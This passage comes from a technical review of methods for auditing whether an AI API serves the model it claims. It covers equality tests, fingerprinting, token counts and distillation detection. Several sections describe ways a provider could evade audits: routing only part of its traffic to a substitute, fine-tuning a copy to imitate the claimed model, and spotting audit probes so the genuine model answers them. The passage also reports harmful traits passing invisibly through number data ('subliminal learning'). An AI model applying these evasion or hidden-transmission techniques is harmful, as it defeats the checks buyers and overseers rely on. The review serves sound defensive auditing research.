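The company also changed the tests. Its version of the MMD test used two answers per prompt from each side, cut to 30 tokens, while Gao and colleagues used ten answers per prompt. In a separate check on Qwen with ten answers per prompt, 50 tokens and temperature 1, the power was again 0.00 for two substitutes at rates up to 25%. But that check kept a composite null of 11 settings, so it doesn't show how the original test would perform against one reference.

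The people who ran this comparison also built the winning method and adapted the methods it was compared with. They fixed the pool, the thresholds and the list of comparisons before scoring any answers from the services, which limits how far they could have tuned the result. I would still trust an independent replication more.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the AI company StepFun, provide a partial check in *CertClaim*. They recalibrated the MMD test over all authorised settings and tried it on full substitution. For five closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, it separated even the hardest substitute perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. For Qwen3.5-27B and Devstral, two open models with closely related substitutes, the AUROC was 0.37 and 0.32, which is worse than guessing. So with a composite null, the MMD test can still catch a different model that answers every request,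 but it is poor at detecting a closely related model or a 10% mixture.

### Quantised copies

A quantised copy is a cheap substitute that changes the text very little. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell eight-bit copies of four models from the originals, using 10,000 answers from each version. Accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%. They cite earlier work in which the same kind of classifier separated unrelated models about 98% of the time. A classifier judges one answer at a time, so it can do little better than chance when the total variation distance between two models is very small.

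Benchmark scores were no better at distinguishing Llama-3 70B from its eight-bit copy. The original scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the copy scored 77.8%. Even a larger drop would be ambiguous if the provider hid its temperature setting, because a higher temperature can also lower a score.

The tests gave mixed results on four-bit copies. Wang and colleagues' tool-choice test accepted a four-bit Qwen2.5-7B and rejected a four-bit Llama-3.1-8B, while both text tests rejected both copies. On short answers, *API-TAIL* almost never flagged commercial endpoints with four-bit weights. On long answers, it flagged one Gemma endpoint in 14% of audits, and that endpoint's only known difference was its four-bit weights. Passing any of these tests is weak evidence about a model's precision.

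### Coding agents

A coding agent is a model that works on a software project through a program called a harness. The harness sends the model the task and the relevant files, runs the commands the model requests, and returns the results. Companies often sell these agents under the underlying model's name. The provider may control the system prompt, the sampling settings and whether the model reasons at length before it acts, so honest variation is wider for an agent than for a plain text endpoint.

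Lu and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-27B in nine settings that its published documentation or common practice allows. When they switched reasoning off, both equality tests rejected the honest service in every audit. Using their own measurements, they falsely accused 69% of honest services when they compared only with the default setting, and 1.4% when they compared with all nine settings.

Collecting more data against a single reference increased false alarms, because an authorised change of setting also makes a real difference to the outputs, which a larger audit is more likely to detect. Across six experiments with open models, the average false-alarm rate of the coding measurements rose from 24% to 37% as the audit grew from one batch of tasks to four.

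Allowing a margin around the default setting instead does not work, because three altered copies of the model were closer to the default than three of the honest settings were. The copies were the official four-bit version, a version with its refusals removed, and a lightly edited one. With a margin wide enough for the honest settings, all three copies passed, and only 26% of all audits of substitutes detected the substitution.

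CertClaim, Lu and colleagues' method, therefore treats the list of authorised settings as part of the provider's claim. The auditor runs coding tasks in each setting beforehand and records how the agent works, including the order in which it inspects, edits and tests, and how many calls it makes. The auditor also sends text probes outside the coding sessions. For each setting, the auditor combines this evidence into one p-value, and rejects the claim only if every setting fails.

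A single setting has to explain all the measurements, because otherwise a substitute could pass by matching the claimed model under different settings. For example, its coding behaviour might fit only with reasoning on, and its text only with reasoning off. When Lu and colleagues served the four-bit copy of Qwen3.5-27B in an authorised setting, CertClaim caught it in every audit, compared with two-thirds of audits when the best-fitting setting was chosen separately for each measurement.

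Across 18 experiments, CertClaim's false alarm rate was consistent with its 5% target, and its average AUROC was 0.992. It was weakest on Devstral, where it missed many copies made by blending in a small share of the previous release's weights. Lu and colleagues reached the closed models through a commercial gateway, so the references for those models are reliable only if the gateway served the genuine models.

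Lu and colleagues also found that the tool-choice test wrongly rejected 20% of honest services, even in the default setting. Wang and colleagues, who designed the test, had seen no false rejections when they compared 36 models with themselves. Lu and colleagues wrote their own version of the test from the paper, so the code may differ. They suggest that the test's threshold ignores variation between sessions.

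Coding behaviour can also help identify a model. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models three small repair tasks, each in two versions. The tasks tested whether a model checks its work, how it reacts when a test run fails for a temporary reason, and what it does when a test contradicts the instructions. On one task, DeepSeek V4-Pro inspected the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 reread the edited file before finishing, and MiniMax M3 ran the tests. Using 272 such measurements, the method identified the right model 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the harness.

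Accuracy dropped when the true model might be missing from the list. With 16 models on the list, the method correctly named and accepted 71% to 76% of samples from those models, and it wrongly accepted 12% to 15% of samples from models not on it. The method also needs a separate set of references for each harness, so it can't yet identify a model inside a product whose harness is unknown.

### Providers that adapt

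The simplest way for a provider to weaken a test is to substitute another model on only some requests. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that their tool-choice test accepted an endpoint that sent half its requests to GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o, and another that sent 60% to GPT-5.4 mini instead of GPT-5.4. A provider that passes while substituting on half its requests saves a good deal of money, although they present the result as a limit on how much a cheating provider can save.

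Lu and colleagues did better on coding agents, partly because they combined several kinds of evidence. With one batch of tasks, CertClaim detected 88% to 100% of services that sent half their traffic to a cheaper model, depending on the claimed model. It detected 71% to 100% of those that sent a quarter (or 30% for closed models). With four batches, it detected all of the services that sent half and 87% to 100% of those that sent the smaller share. Wang, Xie and colleagues left mixed routing for later work.

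The coding tasks alone detected only 36% of the mixed services. CertClaim detected mixing mostly through its separate text probes, which are also the easiest part of the audit to recognise because they don't look like coding work. When Lu and colleagues let the genuine model answer half of one important set of probes, detection fell to 15% for the four-bit copy and 10% for the lightly edited copy. CertClaim still always caught substitutes that also behaved differently on the coding tasks.

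Cai and colleagues argue, but did not measure, that the same tactic would defeat any audit built on well-known benchmark questions. When they asked models about their identity, the models usually gave their family name and developer, but answered questions about size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. Adding a system prompt that identified the model as Llama made the family name unreliable too. Coding behaviour was a more reliable signal under such disguises. In a trial with six models, Wang, Xie and colleagues found that hiding the model's identity did not reduce their method's accuracy on one harness and reduced it by about six points on another.

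A provider can also train its substitute to imitate the claimed model. Wang, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen2.5 model on the tool choices of a larger one. The fine-tuned model passed the test on the 48 tasks used in training but failed on 12 new ones (p = 0.013). This supports Ristea and Mavroudis's argument for keeping some probes private, although the experiment covered only one pair of models and a modest amount of training. A substitute that was merely instructed to copy the claimed model's choices failed the test, even when it was given examples.

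Keeping audit tasks private helps only if they also look like normal requests. Lu and colleagues gave a simple text classifier ten leaked audits, and it recognised at least 99.6% of audits built from artificial coding tasks while mistaking 1% of normal requests for audits. When they drew the tasks from real bug reports in the same software projects as the normal requests, the classifier recognised at most 1.1% of the audits, about the rate expected by chance.

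## Experiments: naming one model among many

An equality test compares an endpoint with a single reference. To identify which of many models is answering, a tester needs output patterns that are consistent within each model but differ between models.

Models also show such habits when a question has no right answer. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner asked 165 models for things like a random number between 1 and 100. GPT-4o mostly chose 42, 37 and 57. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times. Across all tasks, a model's most common answer typically made up 71% of its answers. Bruckner attributes these habits to how a model splits candidate answers into tokens, how often each answer appears in its training text, and how later training shifted the probabilities.

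In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) asked models for random sequences of two words, such as "car" and "sun", and recorded each word's probability at every step. If a model imitated a fair coin, the two words would be equally likely at each step. For most word pairs, one word was at least twice as probable as the other in more than three-quarters of the steps, so the random draw rarely decided the outcome.

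Models also differ in their word choice over longer text, the facts they get right, the mistakes they repeat and the requests they refuse.

### Chosen questions and ordinary text

*LLMmap* (2024) relies on questions chosen to expose such differences. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *One Sequence Is Enough*, list knowledge questions, safety-related requests and prompts in mixed languages among them. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) describes how the released software works:

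1. Send eight fixed queries to the endpoint.
2. Convert each query and each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Feed all the embeddings to a trained network, which condenses them into one fingerprint of 384 numbers.
4. Name the known model whose stored fingerprint is closest.

Parikh cites an accuracy of over 95% for this method on 42 model versions.

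Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which model wrote a text. It picked correctly among ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They traced most of the signal to how often each model uses particular words. The patterns persisted even after another model had rewritten, translated or summarised the text, so the content must also carry some of the signal. Five models from five developers are easy to tell apart, but when Cai and colleagues used the same kind of classifier to separate a model from its own eight-bit copy, accuracy fell to chance.

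### Forty one-word questions

Trained classifiers output a model's name without the reason for it. Parikh's method uses only counts, so a person can check each decision by reading the answers it was based on.

Parikh asked each of the 94 models 96 questions of the form "Name a bird. Reply with one word only.", eight times each, at temperature 1 and without a system prompt. Software reduced each reply to a single answer, skipping openings such as "Sure, here is one:" and merging plurals and spelling variants. A model's profile is the count of each answer to each question. To identify an endpoint, the tester collects new answers and gives every model m the score

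score(m) = Σ log[ (n_m(c, a) + 0.1) / (N_m(c) + 0.1 · V_c) ],

where the sum runs over the endpoint's answers, a is its answer to question c, n_m(c, a) is how often model m gave that answer in its profile, and N_m(c) is how many answers the profile holds for that question. V_c is the number of different answers to the question across all models, plus one. The model with the highest score is the prediction.

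Take three models and two questions, with eight answers per question in each profile.

| Model | "Name a smell" | "Name a poet" |
|---|---|---|
| A | lavender 6, petrichor 1, vanilla 1 | Dickinson 8 |
| B | lavender 8 | Dickinson 7, Rumi 1 |
| C | petrichor 5, lavender 3 | Dickinson 5, Neruda 3 |

Each question has three different answers, so V_c is 4 and every denominator is 8 + 0.4 = 8.4. Suppose the endpoint answers "lavender" and "Neruda". With natural logarithms, the scores are

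- A: log(6.1/8.4) + log(0.1/8.4) = −4.75
- B: log(8.1/8.4) + log(0.1/8.4) = −4.47
- C: log(3.1/8.4) + log(3.1/8.4) = −1.99

The method picks C because the two answers together are about 12 times as probable under C as under B. Neither answer is C's most common one, and "lavender" is slightly more probable under A and B, but only C has ever answered "Neruda".

The added 0.1 stops one unexpected answer from ruling a model out. Without it, A and B would each have a probability of exactly zero, based on only eight samples. The exact amount matters little as long as it is small. In Parikh's tests, adding 0.01 worked as well as adding 0.1, but adding 1 lowered accuracy by about five points.

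Parikh tested the method by building profiles from six of the eight answers and identifying each model from the other two. Guessing would be right 1.1% of the time.

| Questions | Right model, asked once | Right model, asked twice | Right family, asked once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 41.5% | 39.9% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 68.0% | 63.6% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 90.7% | 84.9% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.9% | 96.0% |
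| 96 | 98.4% | 98.7% | 100.0% |

Asking a new question helps more than repeating an old one, especially in a short test. Asking ten questions once each scored 13 points higher than asking five questions twice each. The difference was less than two points between forty questions asked once and twenty asked twice.

The scoring rule contributes a good deal to accuracy. On the 66 questions that every model had answered eight times, it identified the right model from forty answers 92% of the time. Counting how many answers matched each model's most common answers gave only 76%, because this method ignores occasional answers like "Neruda". Measuring the distance between answer distributions gave 65%, because one or two answers per question are too few to estimate a distribution.

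Choosing the questions carefully also improves accuracy. Parikh started with none and repeatedly added the question that most raised the probability of the true model. To avoid overstating accuracy, Parikh chose the questions using half of each model's answers and scored them on the other half. Ten chosen questions, asked twice, reached 81% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for ten random ones. At 25 questions, the advantage shrank to about four percentage points. When Parikh swapped the halves, only four of the first ten questions stayed the same (bird, dessert, landmark and reptile), which implies that many of the questions provide much the same information. Choosing questions this way would probably help less with models outside the panel.

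### Another host and a system prompt

The test answers in the table came from the same collection runs as the profiles. A harder test is to identify a model on a different day or from a different service. Parikh queried ten of the models through the hosting company DeepInfra under random code names, and recorded the guesses before reading the key. With two answers to every question, all ten guesses were right, though this is still compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%. With the best twenty questions, eight were right, and one of the two misses was a near tie. DeepInfra wasn't wholly separate from OpenRouter, the source of the profiles, because OpenRouter sends some of its traffic there.

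To test how system prompts affect answers, Parikh put 31 of the questions to 14 models under two system prompts and compared their answers with the ordinary profiles of all 94 models.

| System prompt | 10 questions, twice | 20 questions, twice | 31 questions, twice | 31 questions, four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (on a later day) | 66% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 60% | 82% | 89% | 94% |
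| "You are Ava, a friendly assistant." | 56% | 74% | 86% | 91% |

The loss is between 6 and 16 points. Added prompts affect identification less than they affect the equality tests, because the answers only have to stay closer to the true model's profile than to any other model's. For the same reason, correctly identifying a model reveals little about how faithfully a provider serves it. This limit also applies to Parikh's later audit of OpenRouter.

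The habits were fairly stable over the study. In a repeat run, the 14 models' favourite answers matched their original ones on 89% of questions. Some of the original runs were three months old, but Parikh had first profiled GPT-6.1 Sol only two days earlier.

### Other short probes

Accuracies from other methods can't be ranked against Parikh's, because the panels differ in which models they include and how closely related those models are, and the methods collect different amounts of text. The methods can still be compared by the pattern in a model's output that each one uses.

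In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner used ten tasks, such as naming a random number, letter or city, in each of four languages. Most models answered each of the 40 combinations 30 times. Bruckner compared two models by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of their two answer distributions from the midpoint of the two. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common, whereas KL divergence can be infinite. The Jensen–Shannon divergence was typically 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.46 between answers from different models.

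Bruckner used this distance mainly to verify a claimed model. The equal error rate, the rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common, was 7.3% with all 40 combinations and 10.6% with eight, or about 120 requests. But the impostors were all the other models on the panel, most of them unrelated to the claimed one, and a closely related substitute would be harder to catch. Verification was also less accurate when the reference answers came from a different provider of the same model, with the AUROC falling from 0.971 to 0.880.

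*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) introduces IRIS, which asks a model for coin flips, digits and short random strings. It computes 179 features of each answer, including how often each symbol occurs and how long the runs are. A classifier converts these features into a probability for each known model, and the tester adds up each model's log probabilities across all the answers. Parikh cites an accuracy of 96.5% on 17 endpoints with eight requests, and 90% on 45 models with 16 requests.

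IRIS can also estimate the fraction ρ in partial substitution. The auditor first sets a cutoff for answers that look untypical of the claimed model, then measures how often the claimed model (α) and the substitute (q) produce such answers. If they make up a share f of the endpoint's answers, then

ρ ≈ (f − α) / (q − α).

With α = 5%, q = 65% and f = 23%, the estimate is 0.3. If the substitute is not on the list, q is unknown, but setting it to 1 gives a lower bound, which is 0.19 in this example. For substitutes on the list, the estimates were within 0.04 of the truth. At ρ = 0.3, average power was 0.85 with a false-alarm rate of 0.017, but these figures cover only pairs of models that the features separated well enough beforehand.

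The FLIPS method of Richardeau and colleagues is designed to tell apart different configurations of the same model, so that a regulator can check whether the public is getting the system it tested. LLMmap and Parikh's method, by contrast, try to give a model the same name however a provider configures it. Richardeau and colleagues varied the temperature, system prompt and precision of 25 models to make 237 instances. Each instance wrote random two-word sequences, which the software converted to bits and summarised in 57 statistics, 31 of them from a standard suite for testing random-number generators. With 32 answers, FLIPS picked the right instance 77% of the time, compared with at most 33% for a version of LLMmap adapted to the same task.

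The panel included models whose weights had been edited to stop them refusing requests. LLMmap generally identified each of these as the original model. That would suit an owner searching for copies, but a safety regulator would want to tell the edited model from the original.

Meng and colleagues asked for 294 integers between 1 and 355 in one long request instead of sending many short ones. Their classifier identified the correct model among 51 candidates with 92.7% accuracy from a single answer and 96.1% from two. Accuracy was 50% when it used only the first 32 integers. Most of the signal lies in simple statistics, such as how often each number or final digit occurs, and a component that reads the numbers in order added only 1.5 percentage points. The training and test answers came from one collection, in which the researchers did not hold system prompts, settings and interfaces constant.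 Some of the accuracy may therefore come from recognising how they accessed a model.

### Facts at the edge of what a model knows

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) checks a claimed model by comparing its answers to factual questions with those of a reference model. Even wrong answers are useful if the reference gives them consistently. Common facts are no use, because other models gave the same answer as the reference 78% to 96% of the time. On very obscure facts, the reference repeated its own answer only 39% to 45% of the time. On questions between these extremes, the reference repeated its answer 84% to 93% of the time, while other models matched it only 44% to 79% of the time.

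The method has four steps.

1. Ask the reference to propose obscure numerical facts in a chosen field.
2. Ask it each question again under different prompts and settings, and keep only the questions that always get the same answer.
3. Ask the kept questions once more. Use the share of changed answers to calculate an upper limit, with 99% confidence, on how often the reference disagrees with itself.
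4. Put the questions to the endpoint, and flag it if it disagrees significantly more often than that limit.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 224 questions remained, and the reference changed its answer on 1.3% of them. That sets the limit at about 4.4%, so an endpoint that answers every question is flagged only if it disagrees with the reference on 16 or more.

Fang and colleagues tried every pairing of 16 commercial models, except those in which the provider would have served a more expensive model than the one it sold. The method caught all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 trials without a substitution. Sixteen trials are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 17%, but 28 further trials with newer models also produced no false alarms.

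They then added role prompts, retrieved documents and different temperatures, and ran other methods under the same six configurations.

| Method | False alarms in 30 honest trials | Detections in 60 substitutions |
|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 | 60 |
| MMD equality test | 29 | 60 |
| LLMmap | 19 | 46 |
| IRIS | 6 | 48 |

Fang and colleagues adapted the rival methods themselves, and the comparison favors their own method. They kept only questions whose answers stay the same when the prompt changes, whereas an equality test is meant to detect such a change. The result still suggests that a system prompt alters factual answers less than it alters random choices. However, the auditor has to prepare questions for each claimed model and can't tell from a flag which other model is answering.

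### Models missing from the list

Parikh has not tested a rule for rejecting poor matches, so an unlisted model gets the name of whichever listed model it most resembles.

Recognising an unlisted model is much harder than choosing among listed ones. Richardeau and colleagues trained a detector for this by hiding some known instances and treating them as unknown. When 10% of the instances were truly new, it caught 41% of them, and only 23% of its flags were correct. If ten of 100 endpoints were unlisted, it would catch about four of them and wrongly flag about 14 of the others. Parikh quotes FLIPS as reaching 96% on a closed list and 90% on an open one, but the current version of the FLIPS paper doesn't support either figure.

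Zhang and colleagues average the classifier's probabilities over each batch and name no model if the highest average is below a threshold that 95% of batches from listed models exceed. A substitute unlike any listed model should fall below the threshold, but an unlisted model closely related to a listed one could still exceed it and be misidentified as that model.

### Close siblings and derived models

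With more answers, the remaining errors fall increasingly within families. At 96 questions, all of Parikh's errors were between members of one family. When Meng and colleagues used one answer, a third of their errors named a model from another family. With four answers, none did, although the classifier still named the wrong sibling about 3% of the time. This matters for audits because siblings and older releases are the usual substitutes.

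Finding a derived model's parent is harder still. In *Beyond QA Matching*, LLMmap ranked the true parent first for only 5 of 22 derived models, and in its top three for 11. One reason is that enough further training can evidently overwrite the parent's output patterns. By Bruckner's distances, a Nemotron model that Nvidia built from Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama, although Cogito v2.1, which its developer trained from a DeepSeek base, was nearest to DeepSeek models. Across Bruckner's panel, the nearest neighbour belonged to the right family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance.

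### Self-reported names

A provider can train a cheaper model to imitate any of these fingerprints. The name a model gives for itself is far easier to fake, since one line in a system prompt can set it.

*Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) describes a model whose developer wanted it to be anonymous. The model, called Ox Alpha, appeared on OpenRouter on 20 August 2026 without a stated developer. Users tried about 300 times to get it to identify itself, but it never gave a credible answer. Six days later, the Chinese company Z.AI revealed that it was GLM-5.3-Flash. Locally run models from the same family have called themselves Claude, so a self-reported name can be wrong even when nobody is trying to hide the model's identity. Xi's procedure gives self-reported names little weight and allows "cannot attribute" as a result.

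### Token counts

Xi relied more on the number of input tokens that a service reports for each request. If two models split text into tokens the same way, their services should report the same counts, apart from a constant difference if one service adds a hidden prompt. Ox Alpha's counts exceeded those of GLM-5.3 by exactly 75 on every text in the main test. The test needed longer texts because, on three short questions, an unrelated model, Step 3.7 Flash, also differed from Ox Alpha by a constant 75 tokens. On longer texts, that difference ranged from 69 to 77.

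Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tested whether the same signal can show that two models belong to one family. Chen sent 30 texts to both models in a pair and, for each text, subtracted one model's token count from the other's. The pair's score is the share of texts with the most common difference. If the difference is 12 tokens on 27 of the 30 texts, for example, the score is 0.9.

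On 12 development pairs, the lowest score for two models of the same family was 0.79 and the highest for unrelated models was 0.53. Chen set the threshold at 0.725 and applied it unchanged to 12 new pairs. Six of those gave no usable result, because services limited the requests, refused them or left out the token counts. Among the other six, both unrelated pairs scored below the threshold, but so did two of the four same-family pairs, a sensitivity of 50%. With only four same-family pairs, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 15% to 85%.

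Both misses were pairs of models whose names suggest they are closely related: Qwen3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B, and dated releases of DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro. The DeepSeek pair scored 0.43, although the undated versions of the same two models had scored 0.79 in development. Chen couldn't tell whether the tokenizer, the hidden formatting around each message or the provider's accounting had changed. Matching counts are good evidence that two endpoints process text in the same way, but models in the same family can process it differently.

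## Experiments: what a student model inherits from its teacher

A student model can inherit only what it learns from the text of its teacher's answers, because it never receives the teacher's weights. A provider could serve a close enough copy under the teacher's name and pass an audit. But if the copying left traces, the teacher's owner could use them to recognise the student in a rival's product.

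### What distillation minimises

Let P be the teacher's distribution over answers to a prompt and Q the student's. Distillation tries to reduce the KL divergence from teacher to student, which splits into two sums:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log P(y) − Σ P(y) · log Q(y).

Only the second sum depends on the student, so minimising KL is the same as minimising the average surprise of the teacher's answers under the student. A developer can estimate this average by collecting answers from the teacher, and can minimise it by ordinary fine-tuning on those answers, without seeing the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher's service returns those probabilities, the student can learn from every candidate token at each step instead of only the chosen one. This is called training on soft labels.

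In the toy example, the teacher gives "all", "the", "your" and "that" probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Suppose the student gives them 0.50, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.08. The total variation (TV) distance is then 0.06, and the KL divergence is 0.0087 nats (the unit for KL with natural logarithms). Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), gives an upper bound of 0.066 on the TV distance, so the bound is nearly exact for one word.

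Per-token divergences add up over a whole answer. Suppose a much better student differs from its teacher by an average of only 0.001 nats per token. Over 500 tokens, the KL divergence is 0.5, so by Pinsker's inequality TV is at most √(0.5/2) = 0.5. Under this bound, an ideal judge shown one answer could identify the writer up to 75% of the time. Divergences also add up across separate answers, so with four answers the bound reaches 1 and no longer limits the judge's accuracy. To guarantee a TV of at most 0.05 on a single 500-token answer using this bound, the developer would have to reduce the divergence to 0.00001 nats per token.

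The student may be closer to its teacher than the bound suggests, because a large KL doesn't imply a large TV. Truncating the toy distribution, for example, made KL infinite but moved only 8% of the probability. To show that a student is distinguishable from its teacher, an auditor needs an event that the two models produce at different rates.

A low training loss also measures the student's fit only on the training prompts. For example, the small Qwen model that learned to imitate a larger one's tool choices failed on new tasks.

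### Capability, style and distribution

A student can match its teacher in what it gets right, in how it writes, or in the whole distribution of its answers. A close match in distribution implies the other two, but a student can match the teacher's ability or style without matching both.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues showed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that a student model can copy its teacher's style without matching its ability. They trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the students' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. However, on benchmarks for tasks that the training data hardly covered, the students closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT.

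Some newer teachers write out their reasoning before answering, and students can improve by training on a small number of these texts. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models on about 1,000 answers each. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems.

| Student | Before | Taught by Llama 3.3 70B | Taught by Qwen3 8B | Taught by GPT-OSS 120B |
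|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32.6 | 34.0 | 36.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39.8 | 42.6 | 45.6 | 53.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.6 | 27.4 | 28.1 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.0 | 48.0 | – | – |

The outputs from Qwen3 and GPT-OSS included their reasoning, but Llama's did not. The dashes mark students that Rawat and colleagues dropped because distillation had not improved them, so the table overstates the typical gain. It also shows only how much the students changed, not whether they still differed greatly from their teachers.

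The student's own capacity matters a great deal. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, trained 24 models on mathematical reasoning from a single teacher. The trained models' average accuracies on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, ranged from 1% to 92%, though some of the best probably did well on it before this training.

Neither experiment measured how close the students' distributions came to the teacher's. Huang, Tong and Chen (2026), in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, provide indirect evidence from models that handle both images and text. They distilled four teachers into 64 students and tried to match students to teachers with existing fingerprints. LLMmap had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing, though it reached 0.77 in recognising models that had been fine-tuned, merged or compressed. The MMD equality test also scored 0.50, but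 this is less informative because it barely beat chance on the modified models.

The students' fingerprints evidently stayed closer to those of the models they started from than to their teachers', so a provider could not count on passing off a student like this as its teacher. For the same reason, the teacher's owner could not count on an ordinary fingerprint to show that the student had been trained on the teacher's answers. These students were small and learned narrow tasks, and a larger student trained on more varied answers might resemble its teacher more.

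### Traits carried by unrelated text

Some traits pass from teacher to student through text that seems unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with lists of numbers. A typical experiment has four steps.

1. Tell the teacher in its system prompt that it loves cats, and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard any reply that contains something other than numbers and separators.
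3. Fine-tune the student on the rest, without the prompt about cats.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

In many cases, the student names cats much more often than before. The journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports that broadly harmful behaviour can spread in the same way. If such traits reached every student, an owner could give its model a harmless quirk and check rival products for it.

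Researchers disagree about how similar a teacher and student must be for traits to transfer. Cloud and colleagues found that the two largely had to share a base model, the pretrained model that developers fine-tune to make others. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must start from the same initial weights. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between models that differed in both initial weights and pretraining text. It also found transfer in both directions between Pythia models of 160 and 410 million parameters, which can't share initial weights because their layers differ in size.

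Much of the disagreement may be about how strongly traits transfer. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which two students learned from the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen2.5 7B model with a preference for cats. The student built on the same model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. A student built on Llama 3.1 8B named cats in a few per cent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training. Each setting had only one training run, though smaller repeat runs showed the same gap.

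A teacher can pass on an ability as well as a preference. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen3.6 teacher that had become better at counting letters answered 11,000 general instructions. Training another copy of Qwen3.6 on those answers raised its letter-counting score by 16.8 percentage points. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions did not improve. A Nemotron student trained on the improved teacher's answers scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

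*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers the explanation that the system prompt shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and that a student trained on the resulting text learns a similar shift. In its experiments, a direction taken from one model lowered prediction error most reliably on text from that same model. This would explain why a different model learns less from the same numbers.

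The effect also depends on how the developer trains the student. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. The rank controls how complex the correction can be. In the paper's experiments, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when all the weights were trained. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers with the training prompt but only 13% with an empty prompt, compared with 9% before training.

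Number sequences are a poor basis for an audit because the signal is strongest when the student shares the teacher's base model, and it can vanish because of a training choice the teacher's owner doesn't control or a system prompt the owner can't see. A rival that distils a model normally collects ordinary answers instead, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work in which traits crossed between model families through natural language. But an owner who finds a shared preference in ordinary text also has to rule out causes other than distillation.

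### Comparing a student with its earlier self

Rawat and colleagues look for the teacher in what changed during training. Their test needs an earlier checkpoint, a saved version of the suspect from before the suspected distillation, and a list of candidate teachers. The auditor asks every candidate the same questions and gives each of its answers the score

score = (average surprise per token under the earlier checkpoint) − (average surprise per token under the suspect).

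Suppose candidate A's answers have an average surprise of 0.80 under the checkpoint and 0.55 under the suspect, while candidate B's have 0.40 and 0.35. Training lowered the average surprise by 0.25 for A's answers and by only 0.05 for B's, which suggests that A is the teacher. A test of raw likelihood would instead select B, because the suspect predicts B's text better.

In the controlled experiments, the auditor chose among four teachers, using questions from a different collection than the training questions. The test identified the right teacher for all 19 students. Choosing by raw likelihood gave the right teacher for 29% of the students taught by Llama and for none of the others. With one Qwen student, 32 training examples were enough for the true teacher to rank first.

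The test also ranked DeepSeek R1 first among ten candidates for each of seven public models whose developers say they trained them on R1's reasoning. It never ranked R1 first when the auditor had only R1's final answers. Many commercial services hide their models' reasoning or return a summary, so an outside auditor may lack the text that the test needs.

A suitable checkpoint matters just as much. For a Llama 3.2 3B Instruct student taught by GPT-OSS, the test worked with an instruction-tuned checkpoint, even one from an earlier release. With the plain pretrained checkpoint, the test never identified GPT-OSS, presumably because the score then included everything the model had learned from instruction training. When the distiller used an unusual prompt format unknown to the auditor, the test identified the teacher for two of four students. Showing the teachers a few of the student's answers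 as examples raised this to three.

Rawat and colleagues added a rule for rejecting the best match in case the true teacher is not on the list. The rule accepts a candidate only if it scores highest on two sets of questions and leads the runner-up by more than a threshold on both. When they set the threshold using other students of the same teachers, the rule detected 13 of 19 students and never named a wrong teacher in 19 trials with the true teacher removed. When they used only other teachers' students, it named a wrong teacher in 5 of 19 such trials. The rule detected only one of seven students of Llama, which wrote no reasoning traces.

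Each false-alarm trial used a distilled student and left its teacher off the list. This measures how often the rule identifies the wrong teacher, but not how often it flags a developer whose model improved without distillation. The rule produced no false alarms in seven trials on the public models, but the true rate could still be as high as 35%.

The researchers also propose a test for students of OpenAI's o1 and o3, which use unusual Unicode characters more often than other models. The test replaces these characters with plain-text codes and measures how much this worsens the suspect's predictions relative to the checkpoint's. The effect was between 0.057 and 0.073 for four students of o1 and at most 0.037 for the control models. The effect was also statistically significant for three controls, so its size matters more than its p-value. One of the researchers was an OpenAI employee, and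 OpenAI helped to fund the work.

### Letting the teacher judge the answers

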